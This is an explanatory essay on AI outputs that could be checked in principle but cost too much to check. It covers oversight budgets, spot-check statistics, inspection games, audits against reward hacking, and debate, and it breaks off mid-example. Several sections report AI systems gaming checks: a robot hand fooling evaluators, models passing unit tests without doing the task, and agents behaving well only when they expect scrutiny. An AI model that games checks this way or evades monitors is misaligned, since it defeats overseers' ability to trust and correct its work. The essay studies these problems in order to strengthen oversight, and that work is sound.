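# When AI outputs could be checked but the check costs too much

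## What it means for an output to be checkable in principle but not in practice

AI systems can produce a literature review, a data analysis or a large code change within minutes, but a person may need days to establish whether the result is right. The evaluator is whoever has to decide whether to rely on the output, which may be a person, a team or another AI system. An output is checkable in principle if evidence about its quality exists or can be produced, and the evaluator would judge correctly after gathering and studying it. It is checkable in practice if the evaluator can reach that judgement with the time, money, access and expertise actually available. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) notes that evaluators may have the necessary information "in principle", given extensive research and effort, but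 that this effort may not be feasible.

Suppose an AI system gives a policy team a report that makes 120 claims, each with a source. Verifying one claim takes 15 minutes, because someone has to open the source, find the passage and compare it with the sentence in the report. A full check, meaning an examination thorough enough to settle whether the report is right, takes 30 hours. The team's oversight budget, the effort it has available for judging outputs, is two hours, which is enough for eight claims. Any team member could verify any one of the other 112, but the team doesn't have time to verify them all before the deadline.

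Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, model the same situation. Their reviewer checks a few claims in a much longer document, for example five of 40 claims when two of the 40 are false. The document passes if neither false claim is among those checked, and the chance of that depends on the document's length and how many claims the reviewer can check. Fifteen minutes per claim is, if anything, optimistic for technical material. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study which found that one AI-written research report can contain hundreds of verifiable statements and that a single hard one can take hours to verify. *FactReview* (2026) timed ten master's and PhD students with reviewing experience. Working unaided, they spent an average of 95.6 minutes on a paper and identified 5.6 issues. With reports from an automated verification system, they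 identified 9.4 issues in 24.8 minutes, so their unaided reviews had not been full checks.

### Missing evidence, incomprehension and cost

An evaluator may be unable to judge an output because the evidence does not exist yet, because the evaluator could not understand it, or because it is obtainable and understandable but would take too many resources to gather. Only the third reason makes an output checkable in principle but not in practice, though the boundaries between the three are not sharp.

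Huang and colleagues asked experts to write research questions for AI systems to answer, and told them to avoid requests for predictions, since no amount of work today can produce the evidence needed to verify a forecast. They also ruled out requests for novel experiments without established evidence. Nobody has the result of a proposed experiment either, but a laboratory may be able to run it. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), which deals with AI-assisted research, counts conducting an experiment among the things a check may require. If money and months of work can produce the evidence, the obstacle to checking is cost.

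Some failures of judgement persist even with unlimited time. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and others in which evaluators of AI-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors although nobody hurried them. But an evaluator who seems unable to judge an output may only lack evidence that is tedious to find. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students to verify reports on questions from their own specialties and hid claims with known answers among the rest. Unaided, the students judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Over later rounds they reviewed verdicts and supporting evidence from AI agents, and their accuracy rose to 90.9%. The students could evidently follow much of the evidence once they had it. It is harder to establish how much of the improvement came from the easier search, because the agents also supplied verdicts and the students looked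 at the same claims more than once.

Checking an output can cost too much even when people know how to do it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, supposes that improved methods let people determine whether any given action of an AI system is acceptable. It argues that applying those methods to every action of a very powerful future model would still cost too much in training, and even more so in deployment. It expects limited oversight to prevent harm in the average case, but not necessarily to prevent rare failures.

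### What makes a check expensive

The cost of a check includes everything an evaluator spends to settle one question about an output. The output's length is a poor guide to this cost, since checking a one-line claim may take a month in a laboratory. According to *Managing Verification Debt*, the time a researcher needs to check a contribution depends on how new it is, what evidence is available, how well the researcher knows the field and how much is at stake in using the result.

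Volume can still make checking impractical. The hundreds of claims in an AI research report are one example, and software offers more extreme ones. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used an AI model to translate Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another in 11 days. (Sumner works at Anthropic, which made the model and owns Bun.) He asks, "How do you review a PR with +1 million lines added?" A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change that others review before it enters the codebase. At one second per line, reading the added lines once would take about 278 hours, or seven working weeks. Sumner relied instead on a test suite with a million assertions and on other AI instances that looked for faults in the code.

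Finding a source takes work beyond reading it. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for verifying scientific references, describes checking one reference by hand as searching scholarly databases, publishers' websites, Google Scholar and institutional repositories, then comparing the title, authors, venue, year and identifiers with the record. This establishes that the cited work exists as described, but somebody must still read it to learn whether it supports the claim. In software, a checker may have to find out where code came from. The forum thread *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)* presents an AI-written change to the OCaml programming language's compiler. One participant replied that it seemed to be largely a copy of work in OxCaml, the trading firm Jane Street's version of OCaml. The submitter answered with an AI-generated analysis that reported substantial differences.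 To check this independently, someone who knows both codebases would have to compare them.

Some errors appear only when somebody reruns the work. According to *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (2026), evaluation systems that examine a scientific paper's code, data and execution records along with its text find failures that reviewing the text alone misses. The software equivalent is to monitor a program as it runs. Sumner says Bun's developers do this on every commit, running their test suite with a tool that detects memory errors.

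Expertise is scarce and narrower than job titles suggest. In the pilot by Huang and colleagues, a specialist in training language models by reinforcement learning often worked more slowly and made more errors when verifying a report on the neighbouring topic of document retrieval for language models. The OCaml submitter said that he was not a compiler developer by trade, and that he could follow the change but would not have known how to implement it himself. He gave his assurance that the code seemed clean and passed all tests, but the compiler's maintainers still had to do the expert part of the review.

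An evaluator with enough time and knowledge to check an output may still lack access to the records needed. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers by nine AI research agents and found that most unsupported numbers were real values attributed to the wrong experiment, metric or run. Such a number looks normal in the finished paper, so to catch it a reader has to trace it through the files the agent produced while working. Code review can require similar records. A commenter on Shlegeris's *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024) says that a reviewer of an AI agent's pull request may need the full record of the agent's actions, as well as an understanding of the codebase, the new tests and the purpose of the change.

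Finally, some evidence takes time to arrive no matter how many people are available. A researcher may have to wait for another expert's opinion or for an experiment to finish. Bun runs fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs to provoke crashes, after a change has entered the codebase. The people who approve the change must either decide without those results or wait for them.

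### From the cleaning robot to a budget per action

The term "scalable oversight" comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper on accidents in machine learning systems. It refers to cases where a designer knows the correct objective, or at least has a way to evaluate it, such as consulting a person, but it is impractical to evaluate it frequently. The system must then extrapolate from a limited number of judgements, and may do so badly.

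Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an office. The real objective is how happy the user would be after spending "a few hours" examining the result. Training involves far too many attempts for that, so the designer substitutes a quick check, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office or whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot that sweeps dirt under the rug passes the test for visible dirt. A quick check may also miss damage that a thorough inspection would reveal. Amodei and colleagues proposed combining occasional full evaluations with frequent quick ones. In their approach, called semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the system observes its true reward on only a small fraction of attempts, though its performance on all of them counts. It has to learn which quick signals predict the true reward, and under what conditions they stop doing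 so. In one variant, the system requests full evaluations of the attempts from which it would learn most.

The term "scalable oversight" has since covered more than expense. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, presents it as a response to two problems, the high cost of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour at all. By 2024, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris thought that discussion had focused too much on extremely powerful systems whose actions have subtle properties that humans cannot understand. He considered it more central that an AI system may take many actions, any one of which people could eventually understand, but that people lack the time to investigate them all. Scalable oversight then aims to get better judgements from a given amount of human time.

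Shlegeris's argument depends on the budget for each action. A project that must oversee many actions has to divide its effort among them. In a hypothetical project with 1,000 hours for 4,000 actions, each action gets 15 minutes. That allowance determines how subtle a problem the overseers can detect, and no project would spend close to its whole budget on a single action. Shlegeris also expects much of the risk from AI to come from early transformative systems that are not much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that a dangerous action by such a system would escape an investigation using all the project's resources, but very plausible that it would escape one limited to the ordinary allowance. This is a judgement about future systems, and he offers no measurements to support it.

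One commenter objected that "understanding an action" is obscure, and asked what there is to understand about an AI system's left turn in a maze apart from its plan for the whole maze. The reply was that an overseer doesn't need to know the best answer to a problem, only enough to tell how good the proposed answer is. Judging an answer is therefore a different task from producing one, and complexity theory addresses whether it is also easier.

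Shlegeris describes two ways in which oversight of adequate quality can still fall short. The budget may yield too few judgements (low throughput), or the judgements may arrive too late (high latency). If people review potentially catastrophic actions before an AI agent may carry them out, slow review leaves the agent idle. Delayed feedback also makes continuous training less effective. The 2016 paper had already touched on both problems, noting that an agent may need to take too many exploratory actions, or take them too quickly, for humans to judge. Adding reviewers raises throughput but does not shorten the wait when a judgement depends on a six-month experiment.

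The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, are able to check any one security report, but the number of reports makes it hard to keep up. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026), who founded the project, reports that it now receives more than one a day on average, double the rate of 2025, and that the reports are typically long, detailed and of higher quality than before. He has to verify each claim, assess its importance, write a patch, find out when the bug entered the code, write an advisory and correspond with the person who reported it. The backlog grows unless the team handles reports about as fast as they arrive. Most reports turn out not to be vulnerabilities. In *Daniel's week, April 11, 2026*, Stenberg (2026) describes a week in which seven arrived and says that most recent reports involved help from AI. The team eventually confirmed one of the seven.

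Shlegeris concedes that his distinction has a limit, because an action could be so subtle that a project would use up all its resources before it finished investigating. In that case, a check that is too expensive is effectively impossible. Whether an output is too expensive to check or beyond human judgement therefore depends partly on how much anyone would conceivably spend. The literature does not draw this line consistently. Casper and colleagues classify mistakes from limited time and attention as tractable, but their discussion of a limitation they call fundamental includes information that evaluators could use only with extensive research.

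### Why the gap matters for training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that evaluators rate highly. Casper and colleagues divide it into three steps. First, people rate samples of the model's output, often by choosing the better of two answers. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to imitate those ratings. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the original model so that its outputs score well with the reward model, which can rate far more outputs than people can.

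Training on human feedback rewards what evaluators notice. Casper and colleagues cite a simulated robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The evaluators saw flat images, and the hand learned to move into their line of sight to the object, which looked the same as moving towards it. These evaluators lacked information, but the survey notes that limits on time, attention or care can have the same effect even when evaluators have all the information they need, and that payment per example gives them a reason to hurry.

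Suppose developers trained a model on two-hour ratings of reports like the invented one with 120 claims. Evaluators under time pressure are more likely to check what is quick to verify, such as whether a cited paper exists. Training would then discourage invented references and do little about real references that fail to support the claim. If evaluators instead picked their eight claims at random, they would catch some false claims of every kind over many reports, and training would weakly discourage all of them.

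## How a limited budget decides what gets checked

An evaluator who cannot check everything has to decide which checks are worth their cost. Let p be the probability that an output contains a particular flaw, d the probability that a check finds the flaw if it is there, L the loss that the evaluator avoids by finding it, and c the cost of the check. The evaluator pays c whatever the check turns up, but avoids L only if the flaw exists and the check finds it, which happens with probability p × d. On average, then, a check pays when

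p × d × L > c

### Why careful evaluators skip expensive checks

Take the report with 120 claims again, and suppose that correcting a faulty claim after publication takes two hours of the team's time. Looking up whether a cited paper exists takes one minute. If 2% of the references are invented and the lookup exposes 95% of those, each lookup saves an average of 0.02 × 0.95 × 120 minutes, or about 2.3 minutes. Opening the source and comparing it with the claim takes 15 minutes. If 5% of claims misstate their source and the comparison finds 90% of those, it saves only 5.4 minutes on average. The team should therefore look up every reference but skip the comparisons, even though misstated sources are more common than invented references. The comparisons would be worthwhile only if correcting a faulty claim took more than about five and a half hours. Rerunning the analysis behind a cited statistic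 takes two working days, so at the same fault and detection rates it would be worthwhile only if a correction took more than about 355 hours.

A fixed time budget can rule out checks that would save more time than they take. Suppose a faulty claim loses the team ten hours. Each comparison with a source then takes 15 minutes and saves 27 on average, so all 120 comparisons are worth doing, but together they take 30 hours and the team has two. It has to rank the possible checks by expected saving per minute, p × d × L ÷ c, and work down the list until the time runs out. Lookups save 11.4 minutes for each minute spent, and comparisons save 1.8. A careful team following this ranking would spend the full two hours looking up all 120 references and have no time left to compare any claim with its source.

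This rule counts the loss to whoever does the checking, who may not bear the damage. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) analyses an employee who decides how much effort to put into verifying work before it ships. The employee's best choice matches the best choice for everyone if the expected penalty for a defect equals the damage it does to others. If the employer audits one output in ten, the penalty has to be ten times the damage. The result assumes that the employee is indifferent to risk and that the employer can collect such a penalty, which is doubtful when the damage is large.

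*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) notes that a client may favour one AI model over another because its output is cheaper to verify.

### What a random sample can find

A team that never opens a source has little basis for estimating p, because it doesn't see how often its sources fail to support the claims. Spot checks can provide an estimate. Suppose six of the 120 claims are false and the team spends its two hours checking eight claims chosen at random. The chance that all eight are true is 114/120 × 113/119 × … × 107/113, or about 65%, so the team finds at least one false claim about 35% of the time.

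Now suppose only one claim is false, but the report's main recommendation depends on it. Eight random checks have an 8/120, or 6.7%, chance of finding that claim. For a 95% chance, the team has to check 114 of the 120 claims, which takes 28.5 hours.

Eight clean results are also weak evidence of one report's general quality. Even if 36 of its 120 claims were false, eight random checks would find nothing wrong about one time in 20. Checking eight claims in each of 50 similar reports would take 100 hours and give the team 400 results, enough to estimate a false-claim rate of 5% across the reports to within about two percentage points. Checking all 6,000 claims would take 1,500 hours. But if each report also contained one decisive false claim, the 400 checks would find only about three of those 50 claims.

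The number of random checks needed to detect a problem depends on how common the problem is, and hardly at all on the volume of output. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a method for auditing companies that run language models for customers, relies on this to keep costs down. In its example, a company deviates from the agreed computation on 10% of requests, and an audit detects a bad response only 1% of the time. Each random audit then has a 0.1% chance of success, so about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of at least one detection, even for a service that handles billions of requests a day. A single decisive error is harder to find in a larger output because it makes up a smaller share of the total. In a report with 1,200 claims, a team would have to check 1,140 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it.

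### Screening before a full check

Evaluators can do better than choosing outputs at random if a cheap check gives some indication of which outputs are flawed. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 outputs are flawed, and that the cheap check flags 80% of the flawed outputs and 10% of the sound ones. It flags 16 flawed outputs and 98 sound ones, so the evaluators do 114 full checks instead of 1,000 and miss four flawed outputs.

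The screen works by changing p. Before screening, one output in 50 is flawed, so a full check that never misses a flaw is worthwhile only if the loss is more than 50 times the cost of the check. About one in seven flagged outputs is flawed, so for those the loss has to be only about seven times the cost. For the 886 outputs without a flag, it has to be about 220 times the cost. If the loss is 100 times the cost, evaluators should fully check every flagged output and none of the others, even though about four flawed ones will pass.

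A second screen helps only to the extent that it catches flaws the first one misses. If it also catches 80% of flaws and its errors are independent of the first screen's, the expected number of flawed outputs that get through falls from four to 0.8, but there are about 88 more false alarms. If it makes the same mistakes as the first, all four still get through.

Producers may also learn what sets off the screen. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026), a paper on AI agents that secretly coordinate, recommends random audits as well as audits triggered by warning signs. Otherwise, agents may learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. Random checks of unflagged outputs also show evaluators which flaws the screen misses, but finding one would take about 220 full checks in this example.

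### When the producer responds to checking

So far p has been fixed, but a producer who knows how often evaluators check may change how often it cheats. Suppose that doing the work properly costs a producer $1, faking it costs nothing, and being caught costs $10. If evaluators check a fraction q of outputs and a check always exposes a fake, faking costs an average of 10q dollars. Faking is therefore cheaper than doing the work if evaluators check less than 10% of outputs. If a check exposes only half of the fakes, that threshold rises to 20%.

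Game theorists study such situations as inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may gain by breaking the rules. Serious work began in the early 1960s, when the US arms-control agency commissioned studies of treaty verification. The survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) also covers accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance.

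*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) works through a simple case, ticket inspection on public transport in Munich. A passenger is indifferent between paying and dodging the fare when the probability of an inspection equals the fare divided by the fine, the same ratio as 1 ÷ 10 above. If inspections are more frequent, everyone pays and the inspectors collect no fines, while if they are rarer, nobody pays. In the only equilibrium, both sides randomise, and the share of passengers who dodge the fare equals the cost of an inspection divided by the fine.

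In Avenhaus's model, the transport company keeps the fine. An evaluator who catches a faked output instead avoids a loss L. If a check costs c and detects a fake with probability d, the evaluator is indifferent about checking when the share of faked outputs, p, satisfies p × d × L = c. In equilibrium, the rate of faking is therefore c ÷ (d × L). If a check costs a twentieth of the loss and never misses a fake, 5% of outputs are faked. In this model, lowering the cost of checking reduces faking, while raising the penalty mainly lets the evaluator check less often.

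The Munich figures roughly matched the predicted inspection rate, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests that regular fare dodgers had learned to recognise the inspectors. Random checks deter people only if they cannot tell when a check will happen.

An inspector who can commit to a schedule in advance does better. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who must spread a few inspections over a longer series of periods, facing someone who can see when each one is used. With one inspection for ten periods, and a penalty equal to the gain from an undetected violation, the paper's formula gives a probability of 1/11 for using it in each of the first nine periods and 2/11 for the last. The extra weight on the last period makes sense because an early inspection leaves every later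 period unguarded. If the inspector credibly commits to this random schedule, the other side obeys the rules as long as the inspection remains unused.

Evaluators can also decide whether to check based on what the producer reports. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) considers a firm that borrows money for a project and alone knows how much the project earned, unless somebody pays for an audit. If repayment depended on unaudited reports, the firm would gain by reporting low earnings. Townsend showed that, among contracts in which a given report either always or never leads to an audit, the best one works like ordinary debt. When earnings are high, the firm makes a fixed repayment without an audit. When earnings are low, it defaults, undergoes an audit and pays less. The principle is to verify the reports that the producer would gain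 by falsifying. A coding agent trained to complete tasks usually gains nothing by reporting failure, so a manager could trust such reports and use the checking time for claims of success.

Townsend also found that random audits can work better than this fixed rule, because the threat of an audit can keep agents reporting honestly at a lower cost. If the penalty for a false report could be severe enough, audits could be extremely rare. But in his model, an audit always reveals the truth. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), which derives optimal policies for auditing agents who may misreport, still lists noisy and partial verification among the open problems.

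### Where training differs from deterrence

Developers who train a model by reinforcement learning also have limited capacity to check answers. They reward answers that pass an easy-to-run check, such as a set of unit tests, and the model may learn to pass the check without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an inspection game between a solver that produces answers and an auditor that decides which ones to examine. As with the Munich tickets, the equilibrium rate of misconduct depends on the auditor's costs and rewards, and harsher penalties for the solver lead to fewer audits.

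The analogy has limits, one of which Agarwal and colleagues state. When they call a behaviour "incentivised", they mean that training makes it more probable, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. A passenger may buy a ticket after reading about the fine, without ever meeting an inspector, but a penalty in training works through the answers that an audit catches, because those change the updates to the model's weights. The updates are also gradual, and Agarwal and colleagues found that the two models do not, in general, settle at the equilibrium, so they adjusted the rewards during training. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced hallucinations on programming benchmarks by up to 52%.

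The effect of a penalty also depends on the other answers to the same question. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, studied group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. In their programming tasks, an answer scores 3.5 if it passes the tests and 0.5 if it compiles but fails them. Suppose a group of 16 contains four hacks and 12 ordinary failures. The average is 1.25, so each hack scores 2.25 above it and training reinforces hacking. If an audit exposes all four hacks and the developers lower their scores to 0.5, the same as the failures, all 16 scores are equal and the group has no effect on the model. To discourage hacking as strongly as the original scores encouraged it, the developers have to give each hack −2.5, which is 2.25 below the new average.

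Li and colleagues tested how to use a limited audit budget on a 4-billion-parameter model that already hacked in about a quarter of its answers. They could audit 33% of the answers that passed the tests, and they gave each hack they caught a reward of −2.5. When they chose answers at random, 46% to 56% of all answers were hacks late in training. When they audited the groups with the fewest passing answers first, hacking fell to near zero within about ten steps, with about half as many audits in total. Training reinforces a hack most strongly when few other answers in its group pass. After the usual scaling, the reinforcement is 3.75 for the only passing answer in a group of 16, and 0.56 for each passing answer if 12 pass.

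The average reward for hacking explains part of this result. At an audit rate of 33%, a hack earns 1.52 on average and an ordinary failure earns 0.5, so the model still gains by hacking. Random audits would have had to cover more than half of the passing answers to remove that gain. Targeted audits could succeed with a smaller budget because each hack's influence on the model depends on the group it is in, which the average doesn't reflect.

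Townsend's remedy for rare checks, a larger penalty, also has a limit in training. Many versions of GRPO divide each score's distance from the average by the group's standard deviation. This scaling limits the push against a single answer in a group of 16 to 3.75, however large the penalty. The other answers, including any unaudited hacks, then all get a small push in their favour. In a second task, Li and colleagues enlarged the penalty to make up for the low audit rate. Hacking fell, but the model's accuracy on new problems ended 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points lower than with targeted audits.

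Random audits can still work under other conditions. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) used a different correction on a model with half a billion parameters, which had to replace digits according to rules. The weaker check covered only the last two digits. Auditing a random 25% of accepted answers raised the share of correct answers and reduced hacking. These experiments used small models and narrow tasks where a reliable stronger check was available, so they provide little evidence about work where the full check is itself a fallible human judgement.

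### Many poor labels or a few good ones

A developer with a fixed budget must also decide how thorough each judgement should be. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) measured the trade-off between the number and quality of labels, using yes-or-no questions made from standard language benchmarks. A small language model supplied the weak labels, and the benchmarks' answers served as high-quality labels. They set notional prices of $0.10 for a weak label and $1 for a high-quality one. They then trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, first on weak labels and then on high-quality ones, and varied how they divided the budget between the two.

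| Budget | Best average accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With very little money, it was best to buy only weak labels, because even then there were too few labels to train the model fully. With a lot of money, it was best to buy only good ones. In between, a mixture did better than either alone. The weak labels moved the model in roughly the right direction until more of them added little, and the good labels then corrected it. At $257, nine in ten labels in the best mixture were weak, and each kind took about half of the money. The boundaries between these ranges are approximate. Mallen and Belrose say that only good labels are worth buying from $1,024 upwards, but the best result at $1,025 still included some weak ones, which took about 4% of the money.

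They also tried to use the good labels more effectively. With a $257 budget, buying them for the examples the model was least certain about raised accuracy from 77% to 79%. Adding two worked examples to each prompt helped more at some budgets, by up to five percentage points.

The experiment applies to models that already have the relevant knowledge and need only a little training to use it. Larger models needed fewer labels. GPT-4o-mini, for example, reached 92% on a broad knowledge test after ten examples. The results may not carry over to long reports or code changes, where a judgement is more than a yes or a no. The weak labels came from a small model, and hurried people may make different mistakes. If nearly all of them fail to notice when a real reference doesn't support a claim, buying more of their labels will not correct the error.

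Later work has studied how to spend human effort on machine-made labels. In one experiment in *ACT as Human* (2025), GPT-4o labelled data and flagged likely errors in its own labels, and people corrected a limited number of them. Even when the human budget equalled the share of wrong labels, training results fell short of those from fully correct data, because GPT-4o missed some of its own errors. A further 10% of budget nearly closed the gap on four of six datasets. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) considers the related choice between data for supervised learning and for reinforcement learning, and reports that supervised data is the better use of a small budget.

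### Whether human effort must grow with the task

If AI systems improve, people may have to check a smaller part of what they produce, but the outputs may also get longer. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models how the two effects combine. A task consists of E decisions. A fraction ν of them are novel, meaning that the AI agent cannot reliably predict what the person wants and has to be told. People also spend effort on verifying the output, correcting errors and dividing up the task, at average costs per decision of c_v, c_c and c_d. Total human effort is then

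H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

A better agent lowers the terms in brackets, but effort still grows in proportion to the size of the task, so a task twice as large takes twice the effort. If an agent cuts the human effort per decision to a tenth and people respond by giving it tasks ten times as large, they work as much as before.

Liang acknowledges that this result is built into the assumptions and calls the derivation "essentially bookkeeping". His simulations add up effort decision by decision, so they were almost bound to produce the same result. They do show how much the constant can change. With 30% of decisions novel, effort per decision was 0.84 for an ordinary agent and 0.36 for a more capable one that corrected many of its own errors.

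Liang assumes that people must inspect at least a fixed fraction of the output, so checking effort grows in proportion to it. Whether this is true depends on what they need to know. If 5% of claims are false, about 59 random checks give a team a 95% chance of finding at least one false claim, whether there are a thousand claims or a million. To find a single decisive error, the team has to check nearly everything, and effort does grow in proportion to the output. Effort could grow faster than the output if errors lie in how the parts fit together, because a report with 120 claims contains 7,140 pairs of claims that might contradict each other.

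Liang also treats decisions as roughly independent. In practice, one instruction such as "use the same citation style throughout" can settle hundreds of them. He replies, without proof, that such instructions reduce the amount of specification but leave it growing almost in proportion to the task. An agent that learned during a task would need fewer and fewer instructions, which Liang thinks is the most likely way for the model to fail. He also predicts that effort either grows in proportion to the task or stays constant, with nothing in between, and concedes that this prediction is the most likely to be wrong.

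Liang also argues that a person has to intervene at intervals because errors accumulate over a long task. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a 100-step task succeeds only 36.6% of the time. To keep the chance of success between interventions at 80%, the person must intervene every 22 steps. Liang writes that better agents reduce the frequency of these interventions only logarithmically, but his formula gives a much larger effect. At 99.9% reliability, the interval is 223 steps. The number of interventions still grows with the length of the task, but each tenfold cut in the error rate reduces it about tenfold.

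The studies that Liang cites as consistent with the model measure how much faster people work with AI, how much they deliver and how often agents succeed. None of them varies the size of a task and records how checking time changes, so they don't test whether checking time grows in proportion to task size. The model also leaves out waiting for experiments and other physical work, so it understates how long checking takes in laboratory science.

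Liang allows an exception for work that a machine can verify. Automated tests or formal proofs could keep the human effort of verification nearly the same however long the output is. People would still have to specify what they want, and on a novel task that effort would continue to grow, because being able to tell whether an answer is correct does not provide the correct answer.

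## What complexity theory says about cheap checks of expensive work

Plans for supervising AI systems on long or difficult tasks usually assume that judging an answer takes less effort than producing it. Leike (2022), then working on alignment at OpenAI, defended this assumption in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. He argues that spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could not play in, that shoppers can compare smartphones they could not build, and that employing people would be impractical if assessing each job took as long as doing it. He also cites NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, where a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet two committees reviewing the same papers agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject.

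The NeurIPS figures are weaker evidence than they look. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree on an average of 62.5% of them. Agreement also doesn't establish that either committee was right, since both may have relied on the same quick checks. Leike limits his conclusion to the task of writing a paper that gets into the conference, and reviewers can decide whether to accept a paper without rerunning any experiments.

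He also names exceptions. Buyers of nutritional supplements rarely have the laboratory equipment to check whether a pill contains what its label lists, and low-quality products often flood that market. If an AI system may have hidden something harmful in code it wrote, people can't safely run the code to test it, and rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding the flaw.

Wei (2025) argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The best tasks for training have solutions whose quality everyone agrees on. Their checks take seconds, run in parallel, track quality closely and rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Wei does not claim that all tasks are like this. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as long as adding them. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing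 it, and a new diet takes one sentence to propose and years to test. Preparing an answer key or a good set of tests in advance makes every later check quick.

A layperson can verify only part of how a website like Instagram works, though Wei gives it as an example of something any layperson can quickly check. They can see that the photographs load, but not whether strangers can read private messages. If the verifier's law is right, training will improve the visible part of such work fastest.

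### Why a quick check needs a certificate

Some properties are impossible to recognise in general, even though producing an example is trivial. Anybody can write a program that stops, such as one that prints a word and exits, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop. A defender of Leike's principle can reply that evaluators don't have to accept arbitrary programs. They can send back any program that doesn't obviously stop and ask for a simpler one. This works unless the producer is skilled at making a bad program look obviously good.

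Evaluators can also ask for a certificate, which is extra material that makes the correctness of an answer quick to confirm. Suppose somebody multiplies two 300-digit prime numbers and sends only the product. The recipient has no known quick way to confirm that the number is the product of exactly two primes. If the sender includes the two primes as a certificate, a computer can confirm it almost at once.

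Complexity theory makes this precise by measuring how fast the work grows with the length n of the input. A procedure runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes is at most some fixed power of n, such as n³. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a polynomial-time procedure can answer. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate of polynomial length that a polynomial-time procedure can confirm, while no certificate passes when the answer is "no". One question in NP is whether some of 100 large numbers add up to a given total. The certificate is a list of the numbers to add. Without it, trying every combination would mean testing about 10³⁰ of them.

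Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that NP contains questions that no polynomial-time procedure can answer. This conjecture is the formal version of Leike's principle, but it is narrower, because a question belongs to NP only if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that can be checked quickly. The conjecture implies nothing about work that has no such certificate, or about work whose producer could have supplied one and didn't.

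A producer can sometimes add a certificate with little extra work. In the earlier example of the report with 120 claims, the AI system could quote the exact source passage beside each claim. If comparing the two took one minute instead of 15, the team could check all 120 claims in its two hours, though it would still need a quick way to confirm that the quotations were genuine. The quotations would not help the team check whether the report had left out an important study.

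### "Here is a bug" and "there is no bug"

A claim that something exists often comes with a certificate, but a claim that nothing of the kind exists usually doesn't. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike considers a language model that points out a bug in a large codebase. If the model gives an input and the line where the program goes wrong, a person can check that one place. The claim that there is no bug covers every input, and a function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, so testing can cover only a tiny fraction of them. A formal proof can sometimes serve as the certificate, but someone has to produce it.

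Literature reviews have the same asymmetry. If an AI system claims that a prior paper contains a result, it can cite the paper and page for the evaluator to read. The claim that no such paper exists covers the whole literature, including work in other languages and under other names. The system can list the databases and search terms it used so that somebody can repeat the search, but the list can't rule out a paper that the search missed.

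When a critic finds no flaws, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the critic was to find any that existed, as with the screens in the previous section. The result is no evidence of correctness if the producer has learned to write bugs that this critic never detects.

Confirming a reported flaw can also take a lot of work. Leike grants that proving a bug may require a complicated test case, and that people may need another AI assistant to find mistakes in the test. He describes a hierarchy in which each assistant helps people evaluate tasks one level harder, and says the difficulty is knowing which level a task is on and therefore when to trust the assistant.

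### A debate over 1,024 sub-claims

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that when no certificate is available, two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge. Training rewards the system that the judge declares the winner, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes and to answer mistaken objections.

Suppose that one system, Alice, has assessed 1,024 clinical trials and reports that 640 of them meet a quality standard. Her total rests on 1,024 sub-claims, one for each trial. Reading a trial takes 15 minutes, so a full check would take 256 hours. A second system, Bob, says that the total is wrong. They could settle the dispute with a method that Irving and colleagues describe for counting prime numbers:

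1. Alice states how many of the first 512 trials meet the standard and how many of the last 512 do, for example 330 and 310. The judge confirms that the two counts add up to 640.
2. Bob names the half whose count he disputes.
3. Alice splits that count between two groups of 256, and Bob again names the group he disputes.
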